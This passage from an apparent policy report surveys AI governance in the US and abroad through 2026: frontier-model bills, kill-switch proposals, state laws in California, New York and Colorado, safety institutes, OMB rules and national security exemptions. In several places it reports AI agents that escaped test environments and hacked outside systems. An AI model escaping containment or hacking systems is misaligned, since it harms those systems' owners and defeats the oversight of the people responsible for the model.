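Other members were not persuaded. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought extreme predictions usually damaged a person's credibility. The same lawmaker supported a proposal for a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI. Members can therefore support a new committee as a way to pay less attention to AI themselves. Some members privately disliked the proposal because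 the committee might take work from existing ones.

The Republican leadership opposed new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected that description but still wanted the industry to take the lead. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch a week after Coxon's warning.

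The alarm also revived older proposals. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old testing bill, arguing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had already hacked public websites. But the House was about to leave for a six-week recess before the midterm elections, and many Democrats spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027, if they won a majority.

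Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing on hacking by AI agents that Hawley held on 30 September. He chairs a subcommittee on disasters, the District of Columbia and the census, which suggests that a chairman who cares about an issue can hold a hearing on it even when his subcommittee is not an obvious place for it.

The witnesses were very different from those Leach studied. They came from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a cybersecurity company, a law school, and METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. No AI developer testified. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, and OpenAI said it had received it only the previous Friday. Leach's finding about industry witnesses may not hold for 2026, but one hearing isn't enough to establish a change.

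Hawley wanted to make companies liable for the harm their AI agents cause. He said anyone who recklessly made a product that crashed a hospital's emergency room should be responsible for the damage. Paul Ohm, the law professor, said current law might fall short because hacking charges can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it wasn't careless. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents.

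Hawley's Republican colleagues mostly talked about China. Rick Scott said repeatedly that the Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst did not want to fall behind. Ashley Moody asked about fraud and harm to children. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. In Roll Call's account, law enforcement came up only when Ernst praised how it and the military use "great technologies".

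### Bills and disputes up to December

By December 2026, Congress had several competing bills on frontier models. They differed in what they would require and which department would be in charge.

| Bill or draft | Sponsors | Main requirement or power | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing of the most powerful models | Energy |
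| Kill-switch bill, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A way to shut models down, and government shutdown orders in some emergencies | Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Published safety frameworks; a three-year override of state laws on AI development | Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December 2026 | Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies; power to block models | Commerce |
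| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff (D) | Government approval before release | Commerce |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Trahan (D) | Checks by independent organisations; power to block models | Commerce |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers the widest range of risks. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and "a significant erosion of civil liberties". Developers would have to take part in the assessment if their systems used more than a set amount of computing power.

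The kill-switch bill is narrower. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu aimed to prevent "catastrophic harm". The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes another proposal, which would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

The choice of department is partly a choice between treating AI as a security matter and as a civil one. Trahan argued for the Commerce Department because the public could see the work there, rather than having it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Yet her interest in the subject began with a security risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Mythos's hacking ability persuaded her to work with Obernolte.

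Their most controversial proposal was to override state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Groups with very different concerns about AI opposed the override. According to the Miami Herald, they included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue".

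Supporters thought a single national rule would be better than fifty different ones. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Democrat Scott Peters said input from researchers and civil society groups had improved the bill between the draft and the July version.

A Senate draft reported in September combined an override with much stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and a power to block unsafe models. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. In October the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her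 own framework for "catastrophic" risks. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

By December the leading proposals had changed considerably. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, none of which would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

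The bills have become stronger, but they have little Republican support. Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of the three, and Obernolte had not joined the revised version of the bill he once led. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills still need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and the president can veto them.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Beyer, Moran and the Democrat George Whitesides are also launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that these efforts will work, because AI companies fund politicians and help write the laws that regulate them.

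### Which members raise which concerns

The table collects examples from the hearings, statements, bills and trackers. A dash means these sources contain no example, but a member may well have raised the concern elsewhere.

| Member | Catastrophe or loss of control | Foreign rivals | Surveillance, privacy or civil liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff (D) | Existential threat; approval before release | – | Limits on military surveillance systems |
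| Blumenthal (D) and Hawley (R) | Tests for loss of control | Tests for weaponisation by adversaries | Tests for erosion of civil liberties |
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | AGI must follow human values and the law | Ban on federal use of Chinese models | – |
| Tokuda (D) | Loss of control by any country | Loss of control by China or Russia | – |
| Moran (R) | Kill switch; automated AI research | Competition with China | – |
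| Slotkin (D) | Limits like those on nuclear technology | Losing a race with China | – |
| Sanders (I) | Pause on advanced AI; ban on superintelligence | – | – |
| Crane (R) | AI race leading to "our own destruction" | – | – |
| Scott (R) and Ernst (R) | – | Staying ahead of China | – |
| Wyden (D) | – | – | Privacy from the executive branch |

Scott and Ernst treated China as a reason to keep developing AI. Tokuda saw another danger to prepare for, which was that China could lose control of its own system. A member's concern about China therefore doesn't reliably show whether they want more regulation or less.

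Schiff's concerns about AI cover national security and civil liberties, and include both a future catastrophe and the government's current use of the technology. Three months before his newsletter on existential risk, he introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal strikes. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* reports that the bill also covers surveillance systems.

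When these members raise civil liberties, they mostly mean surveillance and privacy. None of the examples is about a biased risk score, a wrongful arrest or a defendant's right to challenge software. Even Hawley and Blumenthal's bill refers to a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, a phrase that fits mass surveillance better than an error in one person's case.

This is partly because the selected hearings were about China, American power and hacking. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of pending bills, has one section for civil liberties and consumer protection and another for restrictions on developers and deployers. The sponsors of the civil liberties bills are more likely to express concern about bias than the senators at a hearing on rogue agents.

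## What governments have enacted and which bodies they have set up

By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the competing bills on frontier models, but it had enacted many smaller provisions on AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that authorise military spending and set policy for the Pentagon. State legislatures have done more than Congress to regulate private companies. Presidents and ministers have created or redirected public bodies without new laws.

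A law or a new body is better evidence of officials' attention than of their beliefs. A provision can pass mainly because there was a convenient bill to attach it to, and a provision that most legislators support can fail because a president or a committee chairman opposes it.

### How AGORA counts federal laws

The Observatory, part of Georgetown University, maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Its staff treat each AI-related part of a long law as a separate item, so the five defence acts of the period supplied 111 items, an average of about 22 each, while 19 other laws supplied the remaining 36.

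*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains how items in the archive are tagged. One annotator reads an item in full and decides which of 77 tags apply, and a second reviews the result. They consider only operative text, meaning words with legal effect, so an item gets no tag for bias if it mentions discrimination by AI only in Congress's findings. Some tags describe risks, which are features of a system that make harm more likely, such as bias or poor security. Others describe the harms themselves, such as injury or financial loss.

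To check how consistently people apply the tags, the researchers gave 21 items to two separate pairs of annotators. One of their measures of agreement was a statistic called Gwet's AC1:

AC1 = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The overall score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement, and scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. A high score is weaker evidence of agreement for rare tags than for common ones, because two pairs can score well without ever agreeing on where a rare tag belongs. If each pair applies a tag to one item out of 21, but they choose different items, they still agree on the 19 items that neither tagged, and AC1 is about 0.90.

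Security is the most common risk in the 147 items, followed by reliability and safety. More than half of the security items concern cybersecurity. The Emerging Technology Observatory's examples of safety items include military vehicles that must operate without GPS and a review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks. Because the safety tag covers such different subjects, it is a poor measure of how much Congress thinks about catastrophe.

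"Violation of rights or liberties" is among the three most common harm tags, but the number of items with this tag does not show how much attention Congress gave to unfair treatment by government software. None of the Observatory's examples is about an American agency using a biased system. They are deepfakes, forged digital content, online exploitation of soldiers' personal data, tools to improve veterans' health care, and Chinese AI companies that support detention camps in Xinjiang.

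The 2021 US defence act also covered a civil use of AI. It contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which provided for a subcommittee to advise the president on AI in law enforcement, including bias and facial recognition.

Most of the 147 items ask for studies and assessments, fund research or training, or bring officials and companies together. Few set performance requirements for AI systems. The Observatory concludes that Congress may be more interested in AI's potential than in its downsides. Another possibility is that members who disagree about rules can still agree to commission a report.

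Defence acts also dominate the count because they reliably pass. The act for 2026 was the 65th in 65 years, according to Goss's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. Most other AI bills fail. Suppose members cared equally about military AI and biased benefits software, and drafted 50 provisions on each. If 20 of the military provisions got into the defence act and only one of the others became law, AGORA would show a ratio of 20 to 1. Counting the bills that members introduce would better reflect their interests, though a member can introduce a bill without working hard to pass it.

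### Federal laws since March 2025

The next federal law to regulate AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, dealt with a present harm. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Tikhonovsky describes it in *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law* as the first American law to substantially regulate a type of AI-generated content. In August 2026 it was the only enacted law on Steptoe's selective list of federal AI legislation.

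When Congress passed a separate law binding private companies, it addressed a harm from AI already in use rather than catastrophe or a foreign rival. This is weak evidence of its priorities, because hardly anyone defends the conduct the law forbids, whereas a law against biased hiring software would have organised opponents.

Three days after Trump signed the act, the House voted 215 to 214 for the budget package that contained the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The vote was on the whole package, so it does not show that 215 members wanted the ban. In December 2025, negotiators left another proposal to override state laws out of the defence act.

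That act, for fiscal year 2026, is the most important federal AI law since AGORA's count ended. It passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 AI-related sections in it, compared with an earlier average of 22. However, the act also includes legislation for the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Counts also depend on what qualifies as an AI provision, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives "nearly two dozen" for the same act.

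Many of the AI sections in the latest National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) are about adopting AI faster or keeping Chinese technology out. The act bans the Pentagon from using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gives the Treasury clear authority to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The act also requires some caution. The Pentagon must tell Congress more about its autonomous weapons, and intelligence agencies must track the fairness and lawfulness of their AI systems (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

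The section of the act most relevant to what officials believe about AGI creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how advanced AI could develop, assess what adversaries might do with it, and propose ways to keep human decision-making in place. An earlier draft of the act defined AGI, but the final version does not.

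The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. The law required it to be set up by 1 April 2026 and to report by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it. They warn that busy leaders may hand the work to subordinates and treat the report as a formality. One senator, Jim Banks, asked for a briefing on the committee in March. This section of the law is therefore evidence that somebody in Congress thought AGI worth planning for, but not that the Pentagon's leaders agreed.

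By contrast, the Pentagon argued in its own strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slowed military AI. Kraus thinks the Pentagon may carry out the act's testing requirements less cautiously than Congress intended.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) approved its version of the next defence act in June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. Both versions dealt with autonomous weapons, but the Senate's set out much more detailed rules. Basumallik and colleagues expected members of Congress to add many AI provisions because few other bills were likely to pass in an election year.

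### What state committees wrote about AI

Many states asked a committee to study AI before they legislated. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published reports. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025.

The researchers scored how much 18 reports discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health, education and public safety. In each area, a report got separate scores for benefits and risks, with 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. The highest possible total for either in one area was therefore 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. Across all areas, the difference between benefit and risk scores was far too large to be due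 to chance.

The committees' instructions partly explain this. Eleven committees aimed to promote economic growth and ten to improve government services, although 15 also aimed at responsible governance. The scoring is probably another reason, since the reports often described risks in general terms instead of area by area. A long general chapter on bias could add little to the scores for health or education.

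Migineishvili and colleagues also checked which risks the reports mentioned at all. They compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database that draws on 65 research documents.

| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
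| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The article's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. Three reports would be 17%, so the 16% in the table is probably right apart from rounding.

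This is some of the clearest evidence that state officials were paying more attention to bias than to loss of control. The comparison with researchers exaggerates the contrast, because the database includes only documents written to catalogue AI's risks. States also have little responsibility for weapons or foreign rivals, and the committees wrote before AI agents had broken into outside companies. The zero is still striking, since a single mention in any report would have counted.

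Companies may have influenced the reports' emphasis on benefits. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Even so, the reports mention discrimination about as often as researchers do.

### State laws on frontier models

State committees were a poor guide to what the largest states would enact. California's report dates from 2023, two years before the state passed the first American law aimed at frontier models. New York, which passed the second such law, is not among the 18 states.

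Few state AI laws specifically regulate the companies that develop or use AI. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, examined 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found only 33 that did. Many of the 276 funded research or training. Hayden found 26 laws in 14 states on high-risk automated decisions and discrimination. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* uses a narrower definition and counts 27 state laws in all that affect private developers and users of AI.

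Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists the dangerous abilities the law covers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, acts that would be crimes if a person committed them, and escape from a developer's or user's control.

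The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the 10 million deaths in IST's survey of national security officials, but it still excludes harm spread across many separate incidents, which is the usual pattern when systems are deployed. If a faulty face-matching system led to 60 wrongful arrests in 60 towns, for example, they would not count as a catastrophe.

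California's transparency law for frontier AI models is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which critics attacked as heavy-handed. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports final votes of 29 to 8 in the state Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 37 to 0, before its sponsor added most of the duties on developers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed one bill to have independent organisations assess frontier models and another to set up a register of AI auditors, though neither requires a kill switch.

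New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* reports that the bill passed in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators kept some of the provisions she wanted to remove, and that she signed the bill in December. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

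Hochul signed the final version, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial services department that can make further rules. Route Fifty reports that when Hochul signed the first version, she wrote that she cared about protecting people from AI's dangers and that the federal government did not. Her concern may have been sincere even though she tried to weaken the bill, since she may also have worried about driving away AI developers.

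### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. The law required companies that developed or used "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to assess the effects of systems that helped make important decisions about people.

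Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to simplify it, and they postponed it to June 2026 when they could not agree on changes. Businesses objected to its cost and complexity. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it, and the state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes what changed:

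| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company uses an automated system | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The replacement covers education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services. In effect, Colorado dropped most of its new protections against bias but kept safeguards that resemble due process.

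Suppose a landlord's software rejects an applicant because it linked her to someone else's eviction. Under the new law she can learn what role the software played, correct the record and ask a person to reconsider. But if every record is accurate and the software still rejects too many Black applicants, the law does not require the company to look for the problem. She would have to rely on existing discrimination law, and she may never learn that other applicants had the same experience.

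The replacement passed by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Some legislators who still worried about discrimination may have voted for it because they thought the first law unworkable, while others may have accepted a weaker law for fear of ending up with none. Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

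The new duties begin on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a delay of at least a year in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The October draft rules kept the January date, but the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

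This gives the following position in early December 2026:

| Law | Main concern | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images published without consent | House 409–2; Senate by unanimous consent | In force |
| 2026 defence act | Military policy, including 37 sections on AI | House 312–112; Senate 77–20 | In force |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Assembly 45–7; Senate 29–8 | In force |
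| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Assembly 119–22; Senate 58–1, before the rewrite | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | House 57–6; Senate 34–1 | Begins 1 January 2027 |

Legislators in California and New York also weakened their frontier laws to get them enacted, so Colorado's retreat doesn't prove that states take catastrophe more seriously than bias. The type of duty seems to matter as much as the type of risk, since all three states dropped or avoided stricter demands and ended up with laws that mostly require companies to disclose information. A frontier law is also easier to accept because it affects a handful of developers, while Colorado's first law would have reached thousands of employers, lenders and landlords.

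The Trump administration objected to both kinds of law. Hayden reports that the administration cited Colorado's act and New York's as examples of "woke" regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold funding from some states. Governors and members of both parties protested, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Another federal proposal, in July 2026, singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed the ban.

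### The American and British institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around when Britain hosted an AI safety summit. Britain's government said its institute would examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of losing control of AI.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to study loss of control and launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025. The narrower mandate is clear evidence of what ministers wanted the institute to prioritise, but less clear evidence that they cared little about bias, because Britain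 has separate regulators for equality and data protection.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Under his instructions, the centre would still test for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI and represent American interests against what he considered burdensome regulation abroad.

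The administration kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for the American institute's research partners had removed references to AI safety and fairness, and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House then told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. In these documents, bias means a political slant in what a model writes rather than a tendency to misjudge some groups of people. Measuring official concern by counting uses of the word would therefore mix up the two meanings.

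### The June 2026 order and President Trump's statements

The June 2026 order asked companies for up to 30 days' early access to advanced models, but made this voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In August the White House outlined the scheme to a few companies but did not publish the details. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for them in September and that the group Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

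On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing.

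These actions are stronger evidence of concern than a speech because they interfered with the business of leading American companies. They do not show which danger officials had in mind, because export controls are a national security tool and Congress has given the administration no equivalent power to block discriminatory models.

Trump's statements on AI changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", but on 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that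 "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Trump may have become more worried, or may have been responding to public alarm after Coxon's resignation. Someone can also want security agencies to watch AI closely and still oppose rules for companies, so the statements are less contradictory than they look. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests the White House sees advanced AI mainly as a security matter. A task force led by the attorney general or the health secretary would probably have looked for different problems.

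### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

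The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on health and public security. In practice, however, the EU's priorities are closer to California's. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the fixed list.

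Other parts of the same act give more attention to discrimination, with separate rules for AI in areas such as hiring, public benefits and policing. European legislators put both kinds of risk into one law, while Americans have left most of the work on bias to the states. This does not prove that Europeans worry more about either risk, because the EU makes rules for a whole market and has no annual defence act to which legislators could add AI provisions.

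The Commission may soon put its new powers to their first serious test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But the act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

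## Rules for governments' own use of AI and the national security exemption

The American rules for government use of AI have a similar gap. Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 requires a civil agency that relies on AI for serious decisions about people to test the system, assess its effects and list it publicly. These requirements do not apply to AI inside a national security system, which presidential and Pentagon directives cover instead. The president replaced the main directive in June 2026.

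### How a civil agency must treat a high-impact system

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued M-25-21 in April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, gives agencies a series of duties for high-impact AI. Suppose a benefits agency buys software to detect fraud, and suspends payments when the software flags a claim. The agency has to:

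1. Decide whether the use is high-impact. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and one of them includes fraud detection in government services. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.
2. Test the software before using it, in a way that reflects what will happen in practice. If the seller keeps the code secret, the agency can submit test cases and study the results.
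3. Write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights, with plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the software checks the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
4. Train the staff who use the software, and provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
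5. Monitor the software for errors, security problems and violations of people's rights.
6. Offer claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process is enough.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.
8. List the software in a public inventory, updated at least once a year.

Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not. Small, temporary pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after deciding in writing that the requirement would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary.

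M-25-21 leaves much to the agency's own judgement. The reviewer and the official who accepts the risk both work for the agency. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot use it to sue an agency that skipped a step, though she might have a case under other laws. It also does not generally require agencies to tell people that AI influenced a decision about them. She may therefore never learn that software flagged her claim, which would make a right of appeal less useful to her.

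### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier memorandum had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. M-25-21 merges them into a single "high-impact" label, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

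The larger loss was in due process. M-24-10 told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. M-25-21 dropped both duties. M-24-10 also set more detailed duties on discrimination, including consultation with affected groups. M-25-21 still requires agencies to consider civil rights, but mostly as one part of the impact assessment. In 2026, by contrast, Colorado's legislators kept notice and explanation but dropped the duty to look for discrimination.

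Brookings, a think tank, notes that the new list of high-impact uses also leaves out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. The chief AI officers' job also changed. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", although they still have to manage the risks of high-impact AI.

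Most of the safeguards survived the change of president, even though the Trump administration attacked similar state laws as "woke". Their survival may not mean that its officials worry much about bias, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind.

No replacement for M-25-21 appears to have been published in 2026, and the president's June directive on national security still refers to it as the guidance for other systems. The Office of Management and Budget has added to it with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for language models include terms on its "Unbiased AI Principles". As in the administration's other documents, bias here means political slant.

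### The national security track

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, whichever agency runs them. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from its requirements for high-impact AI in their other systems, though OMB encourages them to follow the same practices. The Pentagon has to meet those requirements for ordinary office systems but does not have to list individual uses in a public inventory. Without the exclusion for national security systems, many weapons would count as high-impact, since one of the 15 high-impact categories covers attacks that could seriously injure people.

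President Biden signed a separate memorandum on national security, NSM-25, in October 2024. The summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* describes rules for responsible use and plans for international collaboration. An accompanying framework listed forbidden uses, including:

- tracking people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of their race, religion, sex or disability;
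- making the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons, a limit that nearly all the respondents in IST's survey supported.

The framework also had its own list of high-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data (physical features like the face) for military or police action. Agencies had to assess and test these systems and keep an inventory, but did not have to publish it. So the Biden administration's security rules addressed bias and civilian deaths, which came up very little in IST's findings.

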